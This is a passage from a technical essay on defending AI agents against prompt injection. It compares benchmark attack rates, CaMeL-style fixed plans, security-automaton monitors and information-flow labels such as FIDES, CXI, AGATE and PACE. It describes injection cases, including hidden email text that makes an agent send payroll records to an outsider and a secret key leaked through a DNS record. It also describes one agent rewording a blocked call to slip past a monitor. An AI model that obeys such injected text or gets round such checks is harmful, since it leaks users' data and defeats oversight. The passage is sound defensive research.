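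Anthropic's other tests of Opus 5 show this bunching directly, because Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The last column below applies the formula, assuming every attempt in a test was independent and equally likely to succeed. All figures are for the model with extended reasoning and no added safeguards.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios breached | Breaches expected if attempts were independent |
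|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 of 129 |

In the browsing test, attackers succeeded in 3.70% of 1,290 attempts, or about 48. All of these successes were in 11 of the 129 scenarios, where attackers succeeded in more than 40% of their attempts.

Earlier results fit the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported another Gray Swan benchmark, in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. An attacker who has failed many times has probably met a case that the model handles well, so the next attempt is less likely to work than the average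 suggests. But attackers can also learn from each failure, and those who do can succeed more often than they would with independent attempts.

The average can mislead someone running a single agent in either direction. Their agent may resist every attack in the test, or it may have a weakness that an attacker finds within a few tries. The average is more useful for estimating the effect of large-scale attacks. Anthropic notes that one malicious instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. If a million agents read such pages and each had a 0.2% chance of following the malicious instructions, the expected number of successful attacks would be 2,000, even if the successes were not independent. This estimate assumes that the attacks and agents resemble those in the benchmark. Most real attacks may be weaker than the benchmark's, which were chosen because they worked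 on several models.

Even with no breaches in the 129 browsing scenarios, the true breach rate could be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations that agents meet, the result would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with attackers succeeding in up to 2.3% of situations. Anthropic instead selected them to be difficult and to make sure that the model saw each attack, so the true rate for everyday browsing could be higher or lower.

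### Fixed tests and determined attackers

Critics of these results argue that testing against a fixed set of attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is. Developers can train a model to resist every known pattern and still leave it open to new ones. Anthropic accepts the point and cites a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, which found that attackers can get past many defences that had looked strong by adapting to them.

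Anthropic's own figures show the danger of relying on a single test. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 only 2.6% of the time, close to the result for Opus 5. In the browsing test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, about eight times the rate for Opus 5. Someone who saw only the first test would have thought the two models about equally safe. VentureBeat described a similar contrast in Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th the figure had reached 78.6%.

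Developers reply that they now test against attackers who adapt. In Anthropic's computer-use test, automated attackers refined their methods on the same scenarios used in the test, with 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually know less about their target, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. On this argument, the published rates could overstate the risk to an ordinary user. The reply is weaker for the coding test, because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios but against earlier models, and attacks tuned to Opus 5 might have done better.

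A low attack success rate, even under stronger testing, is not a guarantee. Training gives no assurance comparable to a processor blocking code from running in a data page. Developers do not dispute this. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's report on Opus 5. Anthropic wrote of its browser extension that even a 1% attack success rate "represents meaningful risk", and that no browser agent is immune.

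The best reply to this objection is that marking does not have to work alone. If a model obeys one injected instruction in 500, and a second layer stops nine in ten of the resulting attacks, only one in 5,000 gets through. This assumes that the second layer works as well against attacks that fooled the model as it does against others, but the ones that fooled the model may be the most carefully disguised. Anthropic tries to keep its layers from missing the same attacks by having its probes check what comes in and its classifier check what goes out. Wallace and colleagues likewise presented their training as a complement to controls outside the model, such as asking the user to approve certain actions.

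## The case for fixing which tool calls may follow which

Instruction marking makes an agent less likely to follow instructions in untrusted text, but what the agent does still depends on how the model responds to that text. A different approach is to assume that an attacker can make the model request any tool call, and to use software outside the model to restrict which calls may follow which. If every sequence the software permits is harmless, the agent cannot do harm through its tools, whatever it has read.

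Memory security developed in a similar way. NX could not stop attacks that reused a program's own code, so researchers looked for ways to restrict the order in which that code could run.

### Control-flow integrity in ordinary programs

Control flow is the order in which a program's instructions run. Most instructions always lead to the same next instruction, but some take their destination from memory while the program is running. ROP exploits function returns, which work this way.

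In *Control-Flow Integrity* (2005), Abadi, Budiu and colleagues proposed a way to restrict these transfers. Before the program runs, software analyses its code and builds a control-flow graph of every transfer the program should be able to make. The software then adds a check before each transfer whose destination can vary, and the check stops the program if the graph does not allow the destination.

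In their example, a function sorts two lists by calling a sorting function twice, each time giving it the address of a small function that compares two numbers. The graph allows the sorting function to call either of two comparison functions, so both begin with the same label, an arbitrary number such as 17. Just before the sorting function calls the address it was given, the program checks for this label at the destination. If an attacker has replaced the address with one that lacks the label, the program stops.

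The labels still allow some wrong returns. The sorting function can return to two places in its caller, one after each call, and both carry the same label. An attacker could therefore make the first call return to the place after the second. Abadi and colleagues prevented this with a shadow call stack, a protected record of the calls in progress that forces each function to return to its most recent caller.

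CFI is meant to hold even if the attacker can change anything in the program's data memory. It still needs NX, because an attacker who could run data as code could write code that begins with the right label. *A Theory of Secure Control-Flow*, a companion paper from the same year, states the assumptions and guarantees formally. The checks added 16% on average to the running time of standard benchmark programs, and 45% in the worst case.

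Abadi and colleagues also examined well-known attacks by hand. They concluded that CFI would have stopped all of them except Nimda and a few similar attacks, which exploited faulty parsing of input, such as web addresses, to make a program launch a dangerous file. They acknowledged from the start that CFI does not stop an attack that stays within the graph.

### A plan made before the agent reads anything

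*Can CaMeLs Talk?* uses "control-flow integrity" to mean that an agent keeps to a plan made from trusted information. The plan is a program, written in advance, that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order, depending on what earlier calls returned.

A plan may contain branches. For example, it might look up a flight's price and book a seat if the price is below $300. Someone who controls the price can influence whether the agent books the seat, but cannot make it cancel a different flight, because no branch of the plan does that.

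CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a working system of this kind. It develops an arrangement that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one language model decides what to do and another reads untrusted text. If a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to be sent to a named colleague, CaMeL works as follows:

1. The planning model receives the request and the tool descriptions. It writes a Python program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to the colleague.
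2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable, and the planning model never sees them.
3. The program passes the notes to a quarantined model, which writes the summary. This model cannot use the agent's privileged tools.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks any security policies that apply to the data in it.

An instruction hidden in the notes reaches only the quarantined model. It may distort the summary, but it cannot add a second email to the program, because the planning model finished writing the program before the notes were fetched.

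*Can CaMeLs Talk?* tested CaMeL with five models, each working as a team of agents, with the data policies in step 4 switched off. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent passed untrusted text to another as an instruction, so none of these attacks broke an individual agent's plan.

Fixing which tool calls may follow which makes an agent less flexible. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures across the study's two benchmarks occurred because the planning model had to settle on a plan too early. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. The planning model also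 has to write code to process results it has not seen, so the researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format.

Some tasks, such as installing a program by following its manual, are inherently poorly suited to a fixed plan because the planning model cannot read the manual before making the plan.

*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of defence, despite the similar name. Its filter ranks the parts of a prompt, with the system's instructions at the top and retrieved documents at the bottom. It then searches the lower-ranked parts for suspicious phrases and imitation role labels before the model receives the prompt. In a small custom test, the filter caught all 100 attacks and flagged none of the 50 harmless requests. It examines one request at a time and does not check sequences of tool calls, so it belongs with the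 instruction hierarchy. Alam and colleagues call CFI an inspiration and do not claim that its theory carries over.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Defenders can also restrict the order of calls without writing out the whole task. Under a sequence policy, the model still chooses each call as it goes, and a monitor rejects any call the policy forbids at that point.

The general theory of such monitors comes from Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered any mechanism that watches a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break a policy. He described these policies with security automata. A security automaton has

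- a set of states, which record what matters about the past,
- one or more starting states,
- a set of inputs, which are the steps the program might take, and
- a transition function, which gives the next state or states for each combination of state and input.

Before each step, the monitor checks whether the automaton has a transition for that step from its current state. If it does, the program takes the step and the automaton moves to its new state. If not, the monitor stops the program. Schneider's simplest example forbids sending messages after reading a file. It needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending.

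He then worked out which policies a monitor like this could possibly enforce. The policy has to meet three conditions:

1. It judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they require that some bad thing never happens. "Never send a file outside the company after reading payroll" is an example. The conditions are necessary for enforcement but not always sufficient, because the monitor also has to be able to prevent the bad thing. For instance, a monitor can't prevent a deadline from passing, even if it stops the program.

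A policy requiring that something good eventually happen fails the third condition. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it. Similarly, Tiffany and colleagues point out that if an injected instruction causes an agent to give up on its task, their system Sapien has no forbidden call to block.

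Secrecy fails the first condition. If an agent answers "yes" to an outsider's question, the answer reveals something about a colleague's salary only if the agent would have answered "no" had the salary been different. The monitor cannot check this because it observes only the run that took place. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after the agent has read the salary, but this also blocks messages that reveal nothing.

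Schneider's result also means that if several monitors watch the same program, they jointly enforce all of their policies, so a company can write one rule about payroll and another about refunds without merging them.

Recent systems for agents apply this idea. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a monitor that can, for example, reject a call if the user has not yet logged in. *Concordat* (2026) makes each tool available only in certain states of a conversation. Its example is an airline agent that must describe a change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. If a hurried customer tells the agent to stop asking and get on with it, a model trying to be helpful may wrongly take this as a yes. *Concordat* treats the customer's decision as a step only a person can take. *LEANGUARD* (2026) also takes into account the state of the company's records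 and whether the agent has already attempted the same operation.

Sapien turns each policy into an automaton that also stores values from earlier calls, so it can limit a refund to a sender and an amount in the transaction history. Tiffany and colleagues contrast this with CaMeL: a CaMeL plan has to carry out the task itself, while a Sapien policy can permit many ways of doing the task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office, banking and travel tasks, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents did. CaMeL's losses on AssetOpsBench were larger, but the two benchmarks are too different to compare directly.

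Rules about the order and arguments of tool calls help most when an attack uses the same tools as the user's task. On AgentDojo, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of attacks, but a simple list of allowed tools ruled out 83–87%, because many of the attacks needed a tool that the user's task did not. Such lists did much worse on Toolathlon, where the attacks targeted tools that the tasks required.

### A payroll rule with two states

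Suppose a company's agent has three tools, which read mail, read payroll records and send mail. To keep payroll data from leaving, the company uses a monitor with two states, "clean" and "exposed". The monitor starts in the clean state and switches to exposed when the agent reads payroll records. In the exposed state, it blocks the agent from sending mail outside the company.

| State | Read mail | Read payroll | Send mail inside | Send mail outside |
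|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Allow, stay clean | Allow, become exposed | Allow, stay clean | Allow, stay clean |
| Exposed | Allow, stay exposed | Allow, stay exposed | Allow, stay exposed | Block |

On Monday, a finance manager asks the agent to confirm a delivery date with a supplier and then send the month's payroll total to the finance director. The agent reads the supplier's email and replies while it is still clean. It then reads the payroll records, which makes it exposed, and sends the total to the director. The monitor allows all four calls because the only message sent after the agent reads the payroll records stays inside the company.

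On Tuesday, the manager starts a new session and asks for a summary of the inbox. Hidden text in an email from an outsider persuades the model to send the payroll records to that outsider. The monitor allows the agent, which starts in the clean state, to read the mail and then payroll. When the agent tries to send the records, it is in the exposed state, so the monitor blocks the message.

A per-call check could not have handled both days, because on Monday the agent needed to read payroll and write to someone outside the company. The check would have had to permit both kinds of call, and those were all the outsider needed on Tuesday. A check on the message's content might have caught the salaries if they appeared as plain figures, but the monitor does not have to detect them. It does not have to detect the hidden instruction either, so it works equally well if the model sends the records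 by mistake.

On Wednesday, the agent sends the finance director another payroll total. The manager then asks it to tell the supplier that the driver should use the rear entrance. This message contains no payroll data, but the monitor blocks the message because the agent has read payroll records. The agent could have written to the supplier first, as it did on Monday, or the manager could start a new session in which the agent has not read them. Neither option helps if the supplier's question arrives halfway through a task that needs the payroll records.

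Schneider's theory predicts this drawback. The company wants to keep payroll information from leaving, but no monitor of this kind can enforce that exactly. The two-state rule is a stricter substitute. It prevents the agent from sending payroll data to outsiders, provided the agent can learn that data only through the payroll tool and can reach outsiders only by sending mail, but it also blocks some harmless messages.

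Both of those conditions can fail. A colleague may have discussed salaries in an email, which the agent can read and forward while still clean. The agent may also have other ways to reach outsiders, such as inviting them to a calendar event. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways of sending messages, "some obvious and others buried deep", and that the policy has to cover every one. Covering them all is especially difficult if a tool runs arbitrary code.

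Harmless work often looks like an attack. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recordings of agents through monitors with five general rules. Each rule required approval before a type of risky action, such as a payment, a deletion or an outgoing message. The monitors flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks in one model's recordings, but also 29.3% of its 123 harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because making payments is a banking agent's normal work.

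Good sequence rules would probably disrupt agents' work less than these figures suggest. The AgentDojo recordings contained no approvals, because the user gives only one instruction, at the start. The monitors therefore flagged every risky action regardless of what came before it, and a simple list of risky tools would have given the same results. Kekatos and colleagues also counted alarms without rerunning the agents, so they could not tell how many tasks would have failed.

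An agent can sometimes recover from a wrongly blocked call. Schneider's monitors halt the program, but Sapien returns an explanation to the model so it can try something else. On Toolathlon, the agent resolved 84% of blocked calls within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 31% of blocked calls led to a permitted one, because most of the blocked calls were the action the task required. Sending the supplier's message on Wednesday is such an action, since no other permitted call would deliver it.

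### How attackers got past control-flow integrity

CFI's history shows how a restriction on order can fail. Some later versions used coarser rules or left out the shadow stack, often to make programs run faster or to protect them without access to their source code. A typical coarse rule let any function return to any instruction that followed a call anywhere in the program. In 2014, several research groups showed that such rules still let attackers reach enough usable code to build an attack.

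*Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, 2015) showed that applying one of the coarse rules to a very small program removed 99% of the destinations available to an attacker. But five code fragments among the remaining 19,611 destinations were enough to run anything the attacker wanted. A policy for agents could likewise forbid almost every sequence of calls and still permit a harmful one. Sapien's tests avoid this problem by checking, for each attack goal, whether the policy permits any sequence that would achieve it.

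Carlini and colleagues then asked how well CFI could work at its best. They defined a "fully precise" static policy, which allows a transfer only if some normal run of the program makes it. Forbidding any more transfers would break the program. Nobody knows how to build such a policy, so the researchers checked by hand that each step of their attacks would comply with it.

Even this ideal version left powerful attacks possible in five of the six programs they studied. In the sixth, the Apache web server, CFI made the flaw they examined useless to an attacker. For two of the five, they could not reproduce the published attack and assumed the attacker had gained control of memory.

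A static policy's weakness is that it checks each transfer separately. Suppose functions A and C both call function B. In normal runs, B sometimes returns to A and sometimes to C, so the policy has to allow both. An attacker can then enter B from A and return to C. Each transfer is valid, although no normal run combines them.

A payroll rule that considered only neighbouring calls would have the same gap. If it only forbade sending mail outside immediately after reading payroll, the agent could get around it by reading an email in between. The two-state monitor still blocks the outside mail because the agent stays exposed until the session ends. A shadow stack gives CFI a similar memory by recording which function made each call.

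When Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled a program's memory, they could run arbitrary code in all six programs without a shadow stack, but in only three with one.

What an attacker could still do depended heavily on the program. In the nginx web server, the processes that handle visitors' requests have no valid path to the code that starts new programs, so with a shadow stack an attacker could not start one. Smbclient, by contrast, carries out whatever commands its user types to work with files on a server. An attacker who controlled its memory could make it do anything on the server that the user could do, without leaving its normal paths. Carlini and colleagues judged that CFI gave it essentially no protection.

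How much it helps to restrict the order of an agent's tool calls depends on the task. If the user asks for a summary of some notes, the plan may include no payment, in which case hidden text cannot cause one. If the user asks the agent to deal with everything in the inbox, a policy that lets it do the job has to permit so much that restricting the order of calls may achieve little.

### The right calls with the wrong data

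A shadow stack does not help against what Carlini and colleagues call "data-only" attacks, which change a program's data but follow the same path as a normal run. Any rule based only on the order of instructions has to allow these attacks, because forbidding them would also forbid the normal run.

Rules about which tool may follow which cannot distinguish between two runs that make the same calls in the same order. Kekatos and colleagues found such a pair in the AgentDojo banking tasks. In both runs, the agent read the inbox, looked up past transactions and then sent money. In the harmless run, it paid a supplier whose account number appeared in the transaction history. In the other, it paid an attacker whose account number appeared only in the text of an email.

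Most attacks that got past Sapien were also about content. On both AgentDojo and Toolathlon, Tiffany and colleagues attribute more than 80% of them to questions of meaning that an exact rule cannot settle. One Toolathlon attack, for example, changes a rejected job candidate into a strong recommendation in a file the agent is supposed to write. The researchers deliberately made these results pessimistic by assuming that an attacker could fool every check that relied on a language model. Of the successful AgentDojo attacks, 36% only made the agent output a particular sentence, which involves no tool call.

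Plans have the same limit. A CaMeL agent that sends a summary to the right colleague at the right time can still send a false one. This can also happen without an attacker. In several AssetOpsBench tasks, an agent could not find data for the specified machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The program that requested the data was already written, so it continued as if the figures were right.

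Carlini and colleagues recommended combining CFI with protection for the data that powerful functions use. Kekatos and colleagues tried a simple version for payments, a rule that raised an alarm only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's records. Compared with flagging every payment, the rule cut the share of harmless banking runs that raised a false alarm from 44% to 24%, but the share of successful attacks it caught also fell, from 79% to 70%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 25 harmless runs, but in a larger set of 700 runs from many models, the rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. To apply it, the monitor has to track where the agent got the account number as well as which calls the agent has made.

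## The case for tracking where data came from

In the two banking runs that Kekatos and colleagues compared, the agent made the same calls in the same order but got the account number from different places. Some researchers treat this as the usual pattern. They argue that a harmful sequence does its damage through the data that passes between calls, such as a password that moves from a file into a message. They conclude that a defence should follow the data and can let the agent make its calls in any order.

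Computer scientists developed the basic technique, information-flow control, in the 1970s. It attaches labels to data, updates them as the data moves, and checks them before the data leaves the system or affects an action.

### Labels, mixing and checks

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to agents in FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. Each piece of data carries a secrecy label, which lists the people who may read it, and a trust label, which is "untrusted" if an outsider could have written the data.

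When an agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label on both counts. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both:

{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

A summary of two documents is untrusted if either document is. By default, a language model's output takes the combined label of everything the model read, because nobody can tell exactly which parts it used.

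Software outside the model checks the labels before each tool call that could do harm. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two rules, which they say are enough for most practical cases:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may make the call only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it or any argument that needs to be trustworthy.
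- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only to people whom the data's label lists as readers.

A payment must satisfy the first rule, while a message can satisfy either rule. An agent may therefore send a secret to an outsider if the user asked it to and no untrusted text influenced the decision.

Some useful work requires exceptions to the rules. Declassification lets secret data pass when the rules would block it, and endorsement lets untrusted data count as trusted for a particular purpose. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime system for agents, notes that researchers classify release policies by what information leaves, who may release it, where and when. For example, a company might let its finance director (who) give the average salary (what) to its auditors (where) after the financial year ends (when).

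### The payroll example with labels

In the payroll example, the two-state rule blocked a harmless note telling a supplier to use the rear entrance, because the agent had already read payroll records. Labels do not fix this if a single label covers the agent's whole context, because everything the agent writes after reading the payroll records then counts as payroll data.

FIDES avoids this by labelling values separately. When a tool returns something more secret or less trusted than the current context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass that name to another tool, or to a quarantined model like the one in CaMeL, without seeing the contents, so its context keeps its old label.

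On Wednesday, the payroll records go into a variable that only the manager and the finance director may read. A quarantined model calculates the total, which gets the same label, and the agent sends it to the director. The main model still has not seen any payroll data. It writes the note to the supplier from the manager's request alone, so the note is labelled public and passes the check.

The table compares the two-state rule with the permitted-flow rule, assuming that an email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients.

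| Message | Permitted readers | Recipient | Two-state rule | Labels on values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll total | Manager, finance director | Finance director | Allow | Allow |
| Payroll records, sent because of hidden text | Manager, finance director | Outsider | Block | Block |
| Note about the rear entrance | Anyone | Supplier | Block | Allow |
| A colleague's email about salaries, forwarded because of hidden text | Manager, colleague | Outsider | Allow | Block |

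The last row closes a gap in the two-state rule, which protected salaries only if the agent got them from the payroll tool.

Variables help less when the main model has to read the contents to decide what to do, as when a user asks the agent to complete the tasks on a list. FIDES lets the main model open the variable, but the model's context then takes on the variable's label, which restricts later calls. The main model can instead query the quarantined model and limit the reply to a fixed set of answers. A policy might let a "yes" or "no" drawn from untrusted text influence an action, because a single bit is too small to contain an instruction.

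With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With its checks on, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

### Context-to-Execution Integrity

A single tool call can contain values that need different kinds of permission. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a coding agent reads the log of a failed test. The log is a good source for the name of the file that failed, but it should not determine which tool the agent uses, whether a change counts as approved, or whether the agent writes to a live database a second time. Santos-Grueiro calls it "authority laundering" when material that should only be evidence gains that kind of control.

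The system, CXI for short, checks each proposed action just before it takes effect. It has four main parts.

**Protected fields** are the parts of a call that select, authorise or direct an action, such as the tool, the recipient and the approval status. Untrusted text may not determine them. In CXI, this rule covers influence as well as copying. If the log led the model to pick a tool, the choice is untrusted even though the tool's name comes from a trusted list. The agent may still quote the log in a comment, which gives the quoted text no authority. If another program later acts on the comment, CXI treats the text as untrusted again.

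A **typed release** is a narrow exception in which trusted code checks a value taken from untrusted text and releases it for one field only. For example, after confirming that a path from the log points to a file in the project, the code can release it as the path of the file to edit. The release does not allow the same text to determine which tool is called or to count as an approval.

**Exact-effect authorisation** covers content that takes effect when a tool interprets it, such as a software patch or a database command. For a patch, trusted code works out which files would change and their contents before and after, then authorises exactly that change. Applying the same patch to a different version of the project requires a new authorisation.

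**Authority for the call itself** is a permission that the agent uses up by making the call. Without it, an outsider's text could cause the agent to repeat a legitimate action or take it at the wrong time, even if every field were correct.

CXI ties all of these permissions to one record of the action, called a manifest, and computes a digital fingerprint of the manifest. If the action changes after the checks, the fingerprint changes and the call fails. An agent therefore cannot combine permissions issued for different actions.

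Santos-Grueiro tested simplified versions of the defence against 20 attacks to see whether the full system needed all its parts. A version that tracked the source of each argument stopped 12. A version with permissions for individual fields but no record of used calls stopped 10, and one with that record but no check on fields stopped 8. The full system stopped all 20 and allowed all six harmless actions. The simplified versions show what each part contributes, but they do not closely reproduce rival systems.

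In one adversarial test of open-weight models, 196 of 300 proposed actions contained an unauthorised field. A prompt explaining the policy helped, in much the same way as instruction marking does, but 67 proposals still contained one. The gate blocked all of them.

### What the unfinished tasks mean

Santos-Grueiro also tested CXI with live agents. In the AgentDojo test, agents safely completed the task in 199 of 720 episodes, each an attempt at one task. The episodes span six experimental conditions and only some used exact-effect authorisation, so this is not CXI's completion rate. In those that did, CXI admitted 204 actions, and Santos-Grueiro observed no actions that ran with an unauthorised field, effect or call.

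The test on software repositories gives a clearer picture of usefulness. It also had no observed escapes.

| Outcome | Episodes | Share of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the task safely | 231 | 58% |
| Software could not parse the model's output | 73 | 18% |
| Proposed change received no authorisation | 61 | 15% |
| Authorised change ran but did not complete the task | 35 | 9% |

An agent that leaves 42% of its tasks unfinished needs close supervision, but CXI's restrictions did not cause all of these failures. The 73 parsing failures might become rarer with a more capable model. In another 35 episodes, the gate worked as intended but the change was inadequate, which CXI does not prevent because it checks only permission, not quality.

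The 61 unauthorised changes, 19% of the proposals that the software could parse, are the best indication of how much the security interferes with the agents' work. Some may have deserved rejection, and others may have been harmless changes that the checking code was too narrow to accept, but the total does not separate them. It also does not show how many tasks the same agents would have completed without CXI.

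The absence of escapes is encouraging, but CXI's own policy determines what counts as an escape. If the policy wrongly classified a dangerous field as harmless, an attack through that field would not count. The guarantee also covers only actions that pass through the gate, so a helper program that can write files directly would bypass it.

### AGATE and combinations of ordinary actions

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) specifically addresses compositional attacks. In one example, maintenance instructions tell an agent to read a "deployment check" value from a file and put it in a DNS record, part of the internet's public address book. Both steps are routine, but the value is the server's secret access key, and whoever controls the DNS domain can read it.

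AGATE checks separately whether someone authorised the action and where its data came from. Authorisation must come from the operator's settings or from a real approval recorded by the software that runs the agent. Writing "the user has approved this" in a document does not authorise anything. Each approval covers one exact set of arguments and, by default, expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

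AGATE tracks data by storing fingerprints of short stretches of the text an agent reads, along with their source. When a later call would cross a protected boundary, AGATE checks the call's arguments for the same text. This check applies even when the agent has permission to use the tool, and no language model takes part in the decision.

The researchers assembled 153 recorded attack chains: 76 from incidents and studies, 49 that test different ways of presenting an attack, and 28 that widen the range of cases. The total is not a count of attacks that AGATE blocked. Some chains have only one step, and in some the model refused. In the DNS example, agents tested without AGATE put a synthetic secret into the record, and the researchers then explained how AGATE could detect it.

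Other tests without AGATE show why a defence might track where data came from rather than judge its wording. Attacks succeeded in 12 of 46 runs when the malicious story was visible in the text, and in 23 of 52 when the text read like routine work. The two groups used different scenarios, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

With AGATE running, the agent made the call the attacker wanted in all 12 business scenarios on a platform where AGATE could only record actions, and in 2 of the 12 on a platform where it could block them. The platforms differ in other ways, so AGATE's blocking may not explain the whole difference. One of the two calls appears to have been a legitimate message to the original recipient. In the other case, AGATE blocked a call to delete mail permanently, but the agent reworded the arguments, and the new call bypassed AGATE because it no longer matched the stored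 text.

Matching text also interfered with legitimate work. AGATE denied at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight denials, five involved legitimate reuse of a file's contents, two were false matches on file names, and one correctly applied the policy. The researchers did not measure how many tasks failed as a result.

### PACE and authority from the user's request

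*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to cut the routes by which data influences an action. It builds a graph of recorded links between data and tool calls. If a path leads from secret or untrusted data to an unsafe effect, PACE finds the least disruptive way to break it, which often means blocking the call. A second check compares the call's effects with permissions derived only from the user's request.

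Li and colleagues tested each check alone on a smaller set of cases. In the AgentDojo cases, cutting paths reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero, but it reduced task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%. Checking effects against the user's request also stopped the attacks, and completion fell only to 64.6%. Legitimate tasks often depend on untrusted data too, so evidence that such data influenced a call is, by itself, a poor reason to block the call.

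The evaluated version of PACE can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effects check approves it. This makes the agent more useful but gives up the formal guarantee that every unsafe path is cut, which applies only to a stricter version. Across eight benchmarks, the evaluated version had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in 76 of 79 comparisons. On the full benchmarks, its task performance was at most three points below that of an undefended agent.

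### Labels that spread

The oldest objection to information-flow control is label creep, in which labels spread until they restrict almost everything. If someone writing a secret report checks a spelling in a shared dictionary, a strict system may mark the dictionary secret, and then mark every document written with its help secret too.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how high-secrecy labels spread through teams of agents working on more than 9,000 abstract tasks. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced a high-secrecy label or ran under one. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents and dividing the work among more agents both reduced this share. But larger teams had more communication links to monitor, and no arrangement stopped the spread. The researchers concluded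 that good design cannot remove the need for declassification. Their simulation was deliberately strict in that an agent that received a high label kept it permanently.

According to Kolluri and colleagues, defences of this type have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that the comparison is unfair because the protected agent must finish its tasks without any human approvals, while the unprotected agent's score effectively assumes that a person approves as many actions as it needs. In practice, many agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, and labels can show which of those actions are safe without approval.

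On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked about every such action needed 48.2 approvals on average across the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4 with the same completion rate, and FIDES needed 18.8. Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that shows the model the labels and rules so it can plan around them. Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent without labels.

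Another reply is to drop labels that a result does not need. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method that estimates which inputs flowed into a tool call and keeps only their labels. With an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, but in 3.9% of episodes it left data without a label it should have had. This approach therefore gives up some of the certainty that made labels attractive.

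### Influence on a choice

Copied text is fairly easy to track, but an agent can also use data without copying it, for example by paraphrasing a document or choosing a tool based on a secret it has read. AGATE lost track of data when the agent reworded its arguments. PACE recognises some re-encoded text but does not cover paraphrase, translation or text split into fragments.

FIDES handles paraphrase by giving the model's whole output the label of everything in its context. But Costa and colleagues note that someone who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may still infer a little about the secret data behind those choices. Preventing this completely would essentially bring back the two-state payroll rule, which would again block the note to the supplier.

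*GIF* (2026) attempts a compromise by estimating how strongly each labelled word or word fragment influenced the model's output. A declassifier then weighs this estimate together with other evidence. In one version, the declassifier is itself a language model, which an attacker might be able to mislead.

Controlling what the model sees avoids the need for an estimate. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies which messages mattered, then has the model answer again with only those in its context. CXI goes further for protected fields. In its strictest form, the model generates each one separately, from an input that contains no unreleased untrusted text. This works best when the operator runs the model. If a provider hosts the model, CXI can verify what the operator's software sent but cannot inspect the provider's processing.

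*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the choice of what to label as an open problem, because a model's context can mix text from several sources. Labelling smaller pieces of text leaves the agent more freedom to act, but only if the system can track those pieces through the model.

### Exceptions and the people who write them

The third objection is that each of these exceptions can be wrong. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks for an agent, which a user can endorse once instead of approving each action separately. But if an attacker had added an eleventh task, the same endorsement would cover it. The researchers' results depend on the assumption that people reject harmful requests, and they acknowledge that frequent prompts can lead people to approve without looking carefully.

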